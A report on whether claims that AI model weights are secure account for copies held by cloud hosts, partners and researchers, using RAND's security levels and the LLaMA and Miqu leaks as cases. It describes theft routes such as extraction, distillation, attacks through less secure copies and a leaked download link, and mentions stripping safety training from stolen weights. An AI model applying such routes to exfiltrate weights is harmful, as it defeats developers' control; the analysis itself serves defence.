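# Cloud hosts, partners and early-access researchers in arguments that AI model weights are secure

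## Why copies held by others matter to a claim that weights are secure

Companies that develop large AI models usually let customers use the strongest ones over the internet without giving them the weights, the file they would need to run the model on their own machines. Several developers have stated publicly how well they guard the weights. In one such statement, a weight-security claim, a developer names certain kinds of attackers and says they are unlikely to obtain the model's weights.

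A developer is often not the only one with a copy of its model's weights. Large models need large data centres, which many developers rent from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some developers have also sent copies to customers, partners or outside researchers. A host is a company whose machines store or run the weights, and a recipient is a customer, partner or researcher who receives a copy with permission. A thief who takes the weights from a host or recipient gets the same model as one who breaks into the developer's own network.

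### Weights, copies and API access

A model's weights are the numbers that training repeatedly adjusts, using a very large body of data, until the model's outputs become useful. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes of storage. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, singles out the weights of an AI system because they are the product of everything that makes training hard, including the data, computing power and engineering. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the estimate it used. A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power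 to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the way its layers fit together, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

Nobody can recall a leaked copy of a model's weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed, and every new holder can pass on a perfect copy. Deleting the file from one website leaves the copies elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that whoever holds stolen weights can also remove the safety training the developer added before release, and that the developer no longer controls who uses the model or for what. In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and perhaps two, of a leading model leaking beyond recovery. It was referring to Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in 2023 after Meta sent it to approved researchers, and Miqu, a model that the French company Mistral had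 given to early customers and that appeared online in 2024.

With API access, by contrast, the customer sends a request to servers that the developer or a host runs, and receives only the model's answer. The developer can limit how many requests each account makes, watch for suspicious patterns, block particular questions and suspend the account. If someone gains API access without permission, the developer can cut it off, and the intruder keeps only the answers already received. API access still carries some risk to the weights. RAND's list of 38 ways to attack weights includes "model extraction", in which an attacker infers weights from a great many answers, and "distillation", in which an attacker trains another model to imitate the answers. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that it was very uncertain how feasible these attacks were.

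An authorised copy is a copy of the weights that the developer has deliberately placed with a host or recipient. It is an intermediate case between the theft of a file and the misuse of an account. A host normally keeps the copy for the developer, who still decides which programs may use the model. A recipient who runs the model independently makes those decisions instead, and the developer may not be able to check whether the file is still where it should be.

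### A weight-security claim as an assurance case

Engineers who have to convince others that a system is secure often write an assurance case, a structured argument that supports a claim with sub-claims, evidence and stated assumptions. When the claim is about safety, they call it a safety case. A claim that weights are secure can take the same form, even if its author has not set it out that way. In outline, it would contain the following.

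- The top claim: over the coming year, the attackers in scope are unlikely to obtain the weights of this model.
- The attackers in scope: for example criminal groups and disgruntled employees, but not the best-equipped intelligence services.
- The controls: encryption, restricted accounts, limits on outgoing data, guards at the data centre.
- The evidence: results of attempted break-ins by hired testers, audit reports, access logs, the record of past incidents.

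Copies held by hosts and recipients affect the argument's top claim, its list of attackers, its controls and its evidence. "The weights" in the top claim means every copy, unless the author narrows it to the copies on the developer's own systems. The list of attackers has to either include or exclude an administrator at a cloud company who copies the file, and people disagree on whether such a person counts as an insider, meaning someone whose position gives access to the protected systems. The host's staff operate some of the controls, and a recipient may operate all of the controls on its copy. To gather evidence, a developer can hire testers to attack its own network whenever it likes, but it usually needs permission to attack anybody else's.

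A claim that model weights are secure holds only if every copy is secure, because an attacker needs only one. The argument must therefore cover the copies on the developer's systems and those at each host and recipient. It must also show that the list of holders is complete, which is easy to overlook because nothing in the argument reveals that a holder is missing.

Software engineering researchers who study security requirements, or what a system must do to be secure, call the unproved parts of a security argument trust assumptions. *Security Requirements Engineering* (Haley, Laney and colleagues, 2008) describes these as explicit or implicit choices to trust some part of the world to behave as expected. Every security argument contains at least one, because an analyst cannot study everything that might affect a system and must assume that whatever is left out will do no harm.

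Haley and colleagues give examples of security assumptions that failed. Most analysts leave out the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, yet Ken Thompson showed in his Turing Award lecture that a compiler could plant hidden entrances in other programs. Some software makers hid secrets inside their programs, assuming the programs would run in friendly surroundings, but anyone who examined the program file could read them. Haley and colleagues also cite CardSystems Solutions, which exposed the details of some 40 million credit cards because it had stored old transaction records where hackers could reach them. The company's security planning didn't cover those records, though they were part of its system, just as a developer's planning would not cover a forgotten copy of a model's weights.

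It is hard to prove strictly that a trust assumption is valid, because the proof would have to rule out both malice and accident. Haley and colleagues recommend a weaker standard, in which the analyst supports each assumption with its own argument, including evidence about the party in question, and makes that argument an explicit part of the overall one. A weak supporting argument weakens every claim that depends on it. If the analyst cannot build one, either the requirement cannot be met or the analyst does not know enough about the system's surroundings, and the designers have to supply more information. An argument that weights are secure should therefore state the assumption that the cloud provider is trustworthy and give reasons for it.

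### Five ways to handle a third party

There are roughly five ways to handle a host or recipient in a claim that weights are secure, and they differ in how much the reader has to accept without evidence.

The easiest way to handle third parties in a security argument is to leave them out and write only about "our systems" and "our employees". The argument still depends on the assumption that cloud companies and customers will do no harm, but only readers who already know about them will notice. Leaving them out is justified if no third party has a copy of the weights. The evidence for that is an inventory of every place the weights are stored and every person or program able to read them. Without an inventory, a reader cannot tell whether the developer shares nothing or forgot to mention its hosts.

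Stating the assumption that a third party is secure at least shows readers what to challenge. The argument contains no evidence for this assumption, so support has to come from elsewhere, such as the host's record of incidents and how openly it has reported them. The assumption also has to specify which attackers it covers. A host that has kept out ordinary criminals for ten years has shown little about what a foreign intelligence service could do there, and if the claim covers such services, the assumption about the host must cover them too.

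Readers can examine contracts and audits as documents. A contract is useful evidence if it states who may open the file, how quickly the holder must report a breach and when it must delete the copy, and if there is some sign that the holder complies. A contract deters carelessness and may bring compensation, but compensation does not undo a leak. For an audit, the reader needs to know its scope and date, what the auditors tested and what exceptions they noted. An audit of a cloud company's general security may not have covered the machines that run the model, and even a thorough audit describes only past security.

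Technical enforcement is meant to protect the weights even if the third party behaves badly. Encrypting the stored file with a key that the host lacks protects the weights in storage, but in ordinary computing they have to be readable in memory while the model runs. Trusted execution environments, parts of a processor designed to keep data unreadable even to the machine's operator, are meant to protect them during that time. The evidence here is a published design, the results of independent attempts to break it, and attestation, a cryptographically signed report of what hardware and software a machine is running, which the developer checks before sending any secrets. The developer still has to trust the chip's maker and the code inside the protected area.

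A claim that weights are secure can declare theft from a third party, such as a cloud provider, out of scope, and it then needs no evidence about that party's security. The narrowed claim can be sound, but it must specify which parties, copies and attackers it excludes, and the top claim must reflect those exclusions. If the top claim still reads "our weights are secure" while the exclusion sits in a footnote, the argument doesn't fully support it. A reader who wants to know how likely the model is to leak has to look elsewhere for evidence about the excluded risks.

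In practice a developer will use different safeguards for different holders of the weights, such as hardware and an audit for its main host, a contract for its customers, and nothing for a contractor it overlooked. The overall claim that the weights are secure is then no stronger than its treatment of that contractor.

### How the chance of a leak adds up

A little probability shows how much the number of holders matters. Suppose that several parties hold copies and that holder i leaks its copy within a year with probability p_i. The model stays contained only if none of them leaks. If the leaks are independent, so that one holder's leak makes another's neither more nor less likely, the chance that nobody leaks is the product of all the factors (1 − p_i), and therefore

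chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n).

If the leaks are not independent, the exact probability of at least one leak depends on how they are related. It is at least the largest single p_i, because a leak by that holder is enough. It is at most the sum of all the p_i, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1, because the sum counts every possible leak at least once.

In an invented example, a developer and three hosts each have a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, and 20 customers with copies each have a 2% chance. The table gives the result for the full arrangement and some variations.

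| Who holds copies (invented figures) | Chance of at least one leak in a year, if independent | Lowest and highest possible without independence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 1% | 1% |
| Developer and three hosts | 3.9% | 1% to 4% |
| Developer, three hosts, 20 customers | 36% | 2% to 44% |
| The same, with the developer's own risk cut to zero | 35% | 2% to 43% |
| Developer, three hosts, five customers | 13% | 2% to 14% |

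If the developer in this example made its own network perfectly secure, the total risk would hardly change. Removing the copies held by 15 of the customers would cut it by almost two thirds. The risk grows with time as well as with the number of copies. If the yearly risks stayed the same and each year were independent, the full arrangement would have about a 74% chance of a leak within three years.

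The limits are wide, and the true chance of at least one leak could be near either end. If all the holders use the same software and the most likely danger is a flaw in it, leaks will tend to happen together, and the chance falls towards 2%. Leaks will seldom coincide if a thief wants a single copy and stops after finding one, and the chance then rises towards the sum of the holders' individual chances.

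The percentages are made up. Real ones would differ between customers and between kinds of attackers, and one careless holder might account for most of the risk. But in real cases too, evidence about a developer's own security bears on one p_i, while someone worried about the model getting out cares about the chance that any holder leaks.

### RAND's security levels

A claim that weights are secure has to specify which attackers they are secure against. Much of the later debate uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and defined a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. For every level, they listed measures they considered roughly the minimum. The right-hand column below lists those that concern hosts, suppliers and extra copies.

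| Level | Attackers that the system should resist, with RAND's rough upper limit | What RAND asks concerning hosts, suppliers and copies |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: one person, several days, $1,000 | Copies mainly in the guarded data centres of standard cloud providers; encryption |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists: one capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Standard cloud data centres still suffice for physical security; the security team reviews all new vendors; the rules apply to every copy on the organisation's network |
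| SL3 | Crime syndicates (ten experienced people, several months, $1 million) and insiders | A small number of centrally managed storage places; a cloud network reserved for sensitive data; no machines shared with other organisations; no third-party service with access to the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state bodies: 100 people, a year, $10 million | At least a separate room for the developer's hardware; trusted execution environments where available; no third-party access to the weights, ever |
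| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states: 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Complete isolation from outside networks, or special tamper-proof devices that never release the weights |

Cloud companies help at SL1, since a small organisation gains many protections simply by using a modern provider. They become an obstacle at SL4, where RAND suspected that a standard cloud service could not meet its storage rules, though a more specialised one might. The SL3 rules are harder to interpret, because RAND allows a developer to keep weights with a cloud provider but rules out access by any third-party service. Both rules can hold only if the host cannot read what it stores or does not count as a third-party service. RAND also requires any supplier whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer, so any assumption that a supplier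 is secure needs to be checked by an audit or a test.

At security level 2 (SL2), RAND calls for consolidating all copies on a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems, because many other protections depend on this. Researchers may still make untracked copies if each one meets the same requirements. SL3 prohibits untracked copies and requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each new full copy. No more than 20 people may be able to make one, and every copy has to stay within the developer's access control system. A plain file sent to a customer to run as the customer likes would not meet that last condition. For models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises, RAND expected that at SL5 the weights would travel only inside tamper-proof devices, which did not yet exist.

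A second copy lets an attacker bypass the defences of the first. RAND gives the example of Uber, where attackers found backups of user data in a less secure environment. For an average technology company with SL1 protection, RAND's experts put the chance that one operation would successfully exploit an additional, less secure copy at 20 to 40% for amateurs, 40 to 60% for crime syndicates or insiders and more than 80% for state operations. Success here means a real step towards the weights, so the chance of a complete theft is lower. Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected tens of millions of security-clearance forms, the attackers used a credential they had stolen from a subcontractor.

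These levels are a guide for calibration, and RAND says explicitly that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

No official register records each laboratory's security level, so any rating relies on individual judgement. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force of about 40 people working on SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun SL4, and that some were much further behind. She noted that nobody states these levels publicly. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at broadly SL3, which would mean protection against criminals and insiders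 but not against states. Both estimates rate companies, whereas RAND defined its levels for systems. A laboratory could deserve SL3 for its own network while a partner held a copy of its best model at SL1, and an attacker would go to the partner.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve the top security level, and work on it has continued since. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, proposed a national effort in the United States to reach it. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a standard for AI data centres at that level.

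## LLaMA in 2023: weights sent to approved researchers

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA. It invited researchers to apply for a copy of the weights, while its large rivals let outsiders use their newest models only through a website or an API. A week later, somebody posted the LLaMA weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could download them.

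### How Meta gave out the weights

In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta described four sizes of the model, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Meta had trained the two largest on 1.4 trillion tokens of text and the smallest on one trillion. Small models trained on that much text perform well for the computing power they need to run. *LLaMA*, Meta's research paper on the models, reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most standard tests at a tenth of the size and could run on a single graphics processor. This made it practical for researchers with small budgets and for anyone else who might obtain the files.

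Meta said it shared the weights because few researchers had the resources to train or run a large model, so few could study how such models work or how to reduce their bias, abusive output and false statements. API access would have met only part of this need, since it does not let researchers examine the weights.

Meta said it would decide on access case by case. Academics could apply, as could people at government bodies, civil society organisations and industrial research laboratories anywhere in the world. The licence allowed only noncommercial use, with a focus on research, which Meta said was to prevent misuse. Following the instructions in the code repository for Meta's *LLaMA*, applicants filled in a Google form and waited for approval. Meta then emailed them a signed link, containing a code that the server checked before releasing a file. They pasted the link into a short script,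 which downloaded the weights to their own machines. After that, little except the licence prevented them from passing the weights on.

*Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (The New York Times, 2023) reported that Meta's legal and policy teams had opposed an open release. They argued that it might give powerful technology to people with bad intentions, and that Meta would be blamed. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that it could attract regulators. Zuckerberg wanted to release a project quickly after ChatGPT's success, and he went ahead.

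### The torrent and the open link

The files appeared on 4chan on 3 March as a torrent. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server that could be shut down to withdraw the files. In *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (The Verge, 8 March), James Vincent reported that several researchers had downloaded the files and considered them genuine. One of them, Matthew Di Ferrante, had found that they matched the official version. If the match was exact, Meta had not put a separate watermark in each recipient's copy.

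Somebody also tried to add the torrent link to Meta's own LLaMA repository on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* describes only a pull request, which is a proposed change that a repository's owners can accept or reject. There is no sign that Meta accepted it, though retellings sometimes say that Meta itself published the link.

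The fullest account of the next few days comes from Shawn Presser, a developer who helped to spread the model and later published a transcript of his interview with The Verge (shawwn, 2023). He said he had started downloading the torrent but found that it would take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, and Presser was soon downloading LLaMA directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes per second. He told everybody how to do the same.

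Meta closed the link within about two hours. Presser recorded the closure at 2:43 in the morning, US Central time, in his GitHub repository, *llama-dl*. By 3:58 he had put a copy of all the files, about 235 gigabytes, on a storage service run by the internet company Cloudflare. He chose Cloudflare because it did not charge for downloads, which could otherwise have cost him thousands of dollars if the model proved popular. His announcement had more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview, and he assumed that thousands of people had obtained the model through him.

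Presser wanted the model to spread and was proud of his part in it, and his download figure is a guess. The timing is better supported because he posted the updates as events happened. His description of the link also fits the instructions Meta published for approved applicants, who each had to put a signed URL into a script.

If he is right, the weights got out in two ways. A recipient's copy reached the public through the torrent, and a recipient's link let strangers download copies from Meta. Meta could fix the second problem, and did within hours. Meta made the links for the next version, Llama 2, expire after 24 hours and a certain number of downloads. Those limits would make a leaked link much less useful, but they don't stop a recipient from copying the file.

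Neither route involved a break-in or a dishonest employee at a cloud company. Cloudflare and GitHub became involved after the leak, when members of the public used their services to share the model or directions to it. The LLaMA case therefore provides little evidence about whether a developer can trust Amazon or Google to store its weights.

### Who had copies, and who leaked one

The leaker's name does not appear to be public. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's source. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research, said only that some people had tried to circumvent the approval process. Her wording could refer to an outsider who applied under a false name, an approved researcher who broke the licence, or the people who downloaded the torrent.

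Some people speculated that a Meta employee was responsible, but Presser doubted it. He thought Meta had been unlucky with an applicant it had approved and sent a link, and that it could identify the applicant by comparing the link in the torrent with its list of links sent. That is plausible, but he was guessing at how Meta's system worked, and the comparison would identify only the link's original recipient. Somebody else could have taken the link or the files from that person's email or computer.

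The number of people with copies is also uncertain. The New York Times reported that Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 researchers outside the company and soon received more than 100,000 requests. Meta's *Llama 2* page, from July 2023, also gives a figure of more than 100,000 requests. Nobody has published the number of applicants who had received a link by 3 March, one week after the announcement, and it may have been well below 4,000.

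If 4,000 independent holders each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 98%. A licence deters people who can be found and who have a reputation or a job to lose, and the approval process had to select thousands of them without a mistake. The LLaMA case is good evidence that approval and a licence do not contain a model when a developer sends it to so many outsiders.

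The leak is weak evidence about how carefully Meta chose the recipients, because with thousands of them a leak was likely even if Meta had checked each one with some care. *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment is more of a pipe dream*, an article in The Decoder, repeated claims from Reddit users that Meta had handed out access without asking many questions. The comments are anonymous, but believable given that the application began with a Google form.

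### Meta's response

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice, for *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, that the company shared its models so that researchers could help evaluate and improve them, and that it still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. On 8 March, Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research* that Meta did not intend to give up its open research practices.

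Meanwhile, Meta was trying to get the copies removed. Vice reported that Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for the public, had posted a notice about one user's LLaMA repository. According to the notice, Meta had asked for the model's removal as an unauthorised distribution of its property. Delangue warned users not to upload the weights.

On 20 March, 17 days after the torrent appeared, a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about Presser's repository. GitHub published the complaint, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), with a note on its response. Because the contractor alleged that most of other users' copies of the repository also infringed Meta's rights, GitHub applied the takedown to the whole network of 403 repositories. Presser's repository offered a script that fetched the weights from elsewhere, so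 the takedown removed only one convenient way to get them. Presser had already observed in his notes that the torrent would stay available and that determined people could get the files without him.

Meta's actions could not make the weights secret again, but they make sense for a company that wanted to defend its licence, particularly the ban on commercial use, against businesses it could sue. Meta had said that its approval process was meant to prevent misuse, but it had never claimed that the weights were secure or promised that they would stay secret. Anthropic did make a security claim in 2025, about its ASL-3 Security Standard, the level of protection that its policy required for the weights of its more dangerous models. The LLaMA leak showed that Meta was wrong to assume that approved researchers would keep the files to themselves, an assumption it had published no argument for, but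 the leak did not disprove a stated security claim.

### What people did with the weights

At first, the cost of hardware seemed likely to limit the effects. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit research laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own the equipment to run the largest version. LLaMA was also a raw model that simply continued whatever text it received. Meta had not trained it to hold a conversation the way OpenAI had trained ChatGPT.

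Volunteers reduced both obstacles within weeks. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the programmer Simon Willison had run the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory. Another user ran the 65-billion-parameter version on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. According to a comment that Presser copied into his notes, this user had stored each parameter in eight bits, which made the model small enough to fit, and rented the processor for $1.50 an hour. People therefore did not have to own the hardware that Biderman had in mind.

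Presser found that the model's poor early reputation was partly due to Meta's sample program. The program had unsuitable settings for choosing the next word and nothing to discourage repetition, so the model often repeated itself. After he changed these settings, he thought the output came close to that of GPT-3. He based this on prompts he tried, many of them about *Star Trek*, and had not run a systematic test.

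Two of the best-known systems derived from LLaMA apparently did not depend on the leak. Researchers at Stanford University trained a version called Alpaca to follow instructions. They had obtained LLaMA under the research licence, according to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*, and they held back Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, built a chatbot for the chat service Discord, which users nicknamed BasedGPT and got to produce hate speech. *Runaway LLaMA* reported that Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately. If that is true, an approved copy was enough for both admired research and notorious misuse, and attributing everything people did with LLaMA that spring to the leak would overstate its effects.

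The leak mattered most to people who would never have applied for access or whom Meta would have refused. Anonymous users could ignore the licence and do as they pleased with the leaked weights, while Stanford's researchers, who had agreed to its terms, were asking Meta what they could publish.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senior Republican and the chair of a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. Hawley's office published the letter as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After ‘Leak’* (2023). The senators put "leak" in quotation marks because they thought Meta should have known that a model released with seemingly minimal protections would spread. They found no sign that Meta had seriously assessed this risk beforehand. The research paper and the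 model card, a document describing the model's properties, included measurements of bias but little about preventing abuse.

They asked nine main questions and set a deadline of 15 June. Several concerned the vetting and the custody of the weights:

- how many researchers Meta had approved, and by what criteria it had selected and vetted them;
- which technical and administrative safeguards it had used to prevent public distribution;
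- what it had done since the leak to track the model's distribution and use;
- whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API, or letting them run the model inside a restricted environment provided by Meta.

The last of these is the most useful for anyone designing such a release. A restricted environment could have let researchers study the weights without getting their own copies, but it would have cost Meta more and made some experiments harder. The senators accepted that sharing a full model permits kinds of research and testing that closed systems do not, and they asked when Meta thought full access was worth the risk.

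The senators' letter gives little evidence that Meta's vetting was lax. They had to ask how many people Meta had approved and how it had chosen them, so they did not know how careful the process was. They inferred that it was lax from how soon the model appeared online, which is weak evidence when so many people may have had copies. Their criticism of the missing risk assessment is stronger, because it does not depend on how carefully Meta vetted applicants. A company that sends out thousands of copies can predict that one will probably leak, and can decide beforehand whether it would accept that outcome.

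The senators also objected to what LLaMA would write. It wrote a note pretending to be somebody's son who needed money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Training LLaMA to refuse such requests more reliably would have helped with the copies sent to approved researchers, but not with copies whose holders removed the safety training.

No written reply from Meta to the nine questions seems to be public. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat to open-source AI* reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter. In a meeting with Meta's staff that week, he reaffirmed the company's commitment to what he called an open science-based approach.

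### Llama 2 and the end of restricted release

Meta resolved the conflict between sharing and restricting its weights by dropping most of the restrictions. About a week after the senators' letter, VentureBeat cited a report that Meta was working to allow commercial use of the next version. Meta released Llama 2 free of charge on 18 July 2023.

Companies could now build products on the model. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) reported that the rules barred using it for illegal purposes or to harass, mislead or defraud people. Meta also said that testers inside and outside the company had tried to provoke harmful answers before the release so that it could improve the model. People still had to request a download, but Meta no longer reserved the weights for researchers.

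Meta had commercial reasons to release Llama 2 widely that would have applied without the leak, though the leak may have made a restricted release look pointless. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had argued for openness before LLaMA came out, according to The New York Times. Fortune (2024) reported that he and Pineau pressed for a wide release of Llama 2 because they thought outside developers would improve the model faster and more cheaply, and because Meta was lagging behind its rivals. In an interview that the NZ Herald reprinted, LeCun predicted that the open platform would win.

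Because Meta's new policy was to give its weights to the public, a leak could only make them available early, as happened in 2024 when Llama 3.1 405B appeared online before its official release.

### Did the leak do more good than harm?

Many researchers and developers welcomed the wider access. Presser expected the benefits to exceed the harm by at least ten to one. He thought using a language model to do evil took talent, dedication and time, which criminals tend to lack. Di Ferrante told The Verge that open systems were a net good because they kept companies such as OpenAI from monopolizing complex models. *Runaway LLaMA* concluded that openness brought more benefit overall, but acknowledged that the risk of spam, scams and propaganda was real.

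Christopher Manning, the director of the Stanford AI Lab, made the case more carefully to VentureBeat after the senators' letter. He acknowledged that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation. But he did not consider its release an unacceptable risk, because the model was smaller and less capable than the largest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and not dramatically bigger than models that volunteers had already published. He thought that withholding LLaMA would have made little difference because others were publishing comparable models, such as Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model from a research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building an open reproduction of LLaMA, dismissed the senators' fear of spam. Prakash, who had helped to build a widely used spam filter, said that spammers had much cheaper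 ways to write their messages.

Critics answered that nobody yet knew what the model could do. CyberScoop reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written in his newsletter that every additional widely available model created another chance for somebody to find a truly dangerous ability in it. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, objected that the leak let any malicious person who looked for LLaMA find it, while the public still had no official access, which limited the benefits of openness. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish expected a wave of personalised spam and phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

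The public record from 2023 does not settle who was right about the harm. The Verge's report on the leak cited the bloggers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who observed that there seemed to be no documented cases of the malicious use people had predicted for language models. But that report appeared five days after the torrent, too soon for LLaMA to have had much effect. By June the senators could list dating profiles and automated conversations on Tinder, which are far less serious than the disasters some had feared. The number of known cases may also have been low because misuse was hard to trace, since a person running a private copy leaves no record with Meta. The benefits were easier to see because the people who produced them wanted credit.

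Biderman worried that ignoring the terms on which a company shares a model would damage trust between companies and academics and make companies less willing to release anything. Meta instead released its next model more openly. But other developers may have reacted as she feared and decided, without saying so, not to send weights to researchers.

The defence of the leak relied heavily on the model's limits. Manning compared LLaMA with larger systems, and Zuckerberg did the same in June 2023. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI and plans to keep it that way* reported that Zuckerberg thought Meta would have to reconsider its openness if AI reached superintelligence. Presser raised the familiar comparison with random people experimenting with nuclear weapons in their basements. He said he would not want that, but that AI was not there yet, though he thought it might become dangerous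 within the next ten years.

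## Miqu in 2024: weights sent to early customers

Mistral's chief executive said that the company had trained one of its early models so that it could start working with "a few selected customers". That model leaked in January 2024, less than eleven months after LLaMA did. Meta had shared LLaMA's weights with many researchers, so comparing the two leaks helps to show whether weights are safer with a small group of business customers.

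### An anonymous upload

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called miqudev uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. The model's page, miqudev's *miqu 70b*, named no author or licence. The prompt format it specified, meaning the markers for where a user's request begins and ends, was Mistral's. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous 4chan user, possibly miqudev, posted a link to the files on the same day.

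People who downloaded the model compared it with Mistral's own models. One user said that Miqu beat Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only through an API, on EQ-Bench, a test of how well a model judges the feelings of characters in a dialogue. TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak unveils Miqu 70b and Mistral 70b* (2024) reproduced the post. Another user, whom Second State (2024) quoted, placed Miqu just behind Mistral Medium on MT-bench, a test of conversation. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest openly released model, in most early tests, and in one it lost only to GPT-4. These were quick tests by individuals, and one of the results that impressed people came from 18 multiple-choice questions about German data protection.

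Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Some users suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, because it often released models without announcement. Others suspected an employee or a customer. The prompt format and the scores were reasonable grounds for connecting the model with Mistral, but they did not show how the files had got out.

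### What Mistral said and did

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, responded on X on 31 January that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had trained and distributed "quite openly". Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its entire computing cluster. Pretraining, the main stage of training, finished in September 2023, on the day Mistral released its first language model, Mistral 7B, so the leaked model was about four months old.

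Mensch may have meant by "quite openly" that Mistral sent out the files with few conditions, or only that it made no secret of the model. He did not say how many customers had copies, what their contracts required or how Mistral knew who was responsible. Nobody appears to have publicly named the customer or the employee.

The public account of the leak depends almost entirely on this one statement, and Mensch had reasons to play the leak down. Calling the model old would reassure paying customers that they were getting something better, and blaming a customer's employee was less embarrassing than blaming one of Mistral's own. Still, nothing published since seems to contradict him.

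Mensch also responded on Hugging Face by proposing an edit to the model's page. Both VentureBeat and The Decoder reported his suggestion that the uploader "might consider attribution", though VentureBeat described it as a comment. His Hugging Face profile, *Arthur Mensch*, confirms that the edit came from his account. The uploader accepted it, and the file list in miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* shows the edit with Mensch's name beside it.

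Mistral does not appear to have asked for the files to be taken down, and they were still on Hugging Face about a year later. In a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one user requested their removal out of respect for Mistral and for fear that the precedent would discourage other companies from sharing models. Others replied that they would upload the files again or share them by torrent. Meta had filed copyright complaints against copies of LLaMA, but Mistral may have concluded that a takedown would achieve little. Its restraint also earned it goodwill. In *Might consider attribution*, the discussion attached to Mensch's edit, many users praised the company, and several asked it to publish the original weights as well.

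### What a quantised copy gives away

Quantisation means storing a model's weights at lower precision to save space. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. A simple 4-bit method divides the weights into small blocks and picks a step size s for each block. It then replaces each weight w with the whole number q from −8 to 7 that brings s × q closest to w. With a step of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.234 is stored as 2 and read back as 0.2. For weights within the block's range, the error is at most half a step.

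Miqu has about 69 billion parameters, so its weights would fill about 138 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The uploader posted three smaller versions. The averages in the table, calculated from the file sizes, are higher than the numbers in the file names because the format also stores the step sizes and keeps some weights at higher precision.

| File | Size | Average bits per weight | Share of the 16-bit size |
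|---|---|---|---|
| q2_K | 25.5 GB | 3.0 | 18% |
| q4_k_m | 41.4 GB | 4.8 | 30% |
| q5_K_M | 48.8 GB | 5.7 | 35% |

A quantised model keeps most of its ability because each step of its calculation adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs, and many of the small rounding errors cancel out. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's origin, describes quantisation as changing parameter values while preserving what the model can do. This holds only down to a certain precision. In *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) quantised one group of weights in five recent models. All five became unusable at 2 bits, and two already failed at 3 bits with the simplest rounding method.

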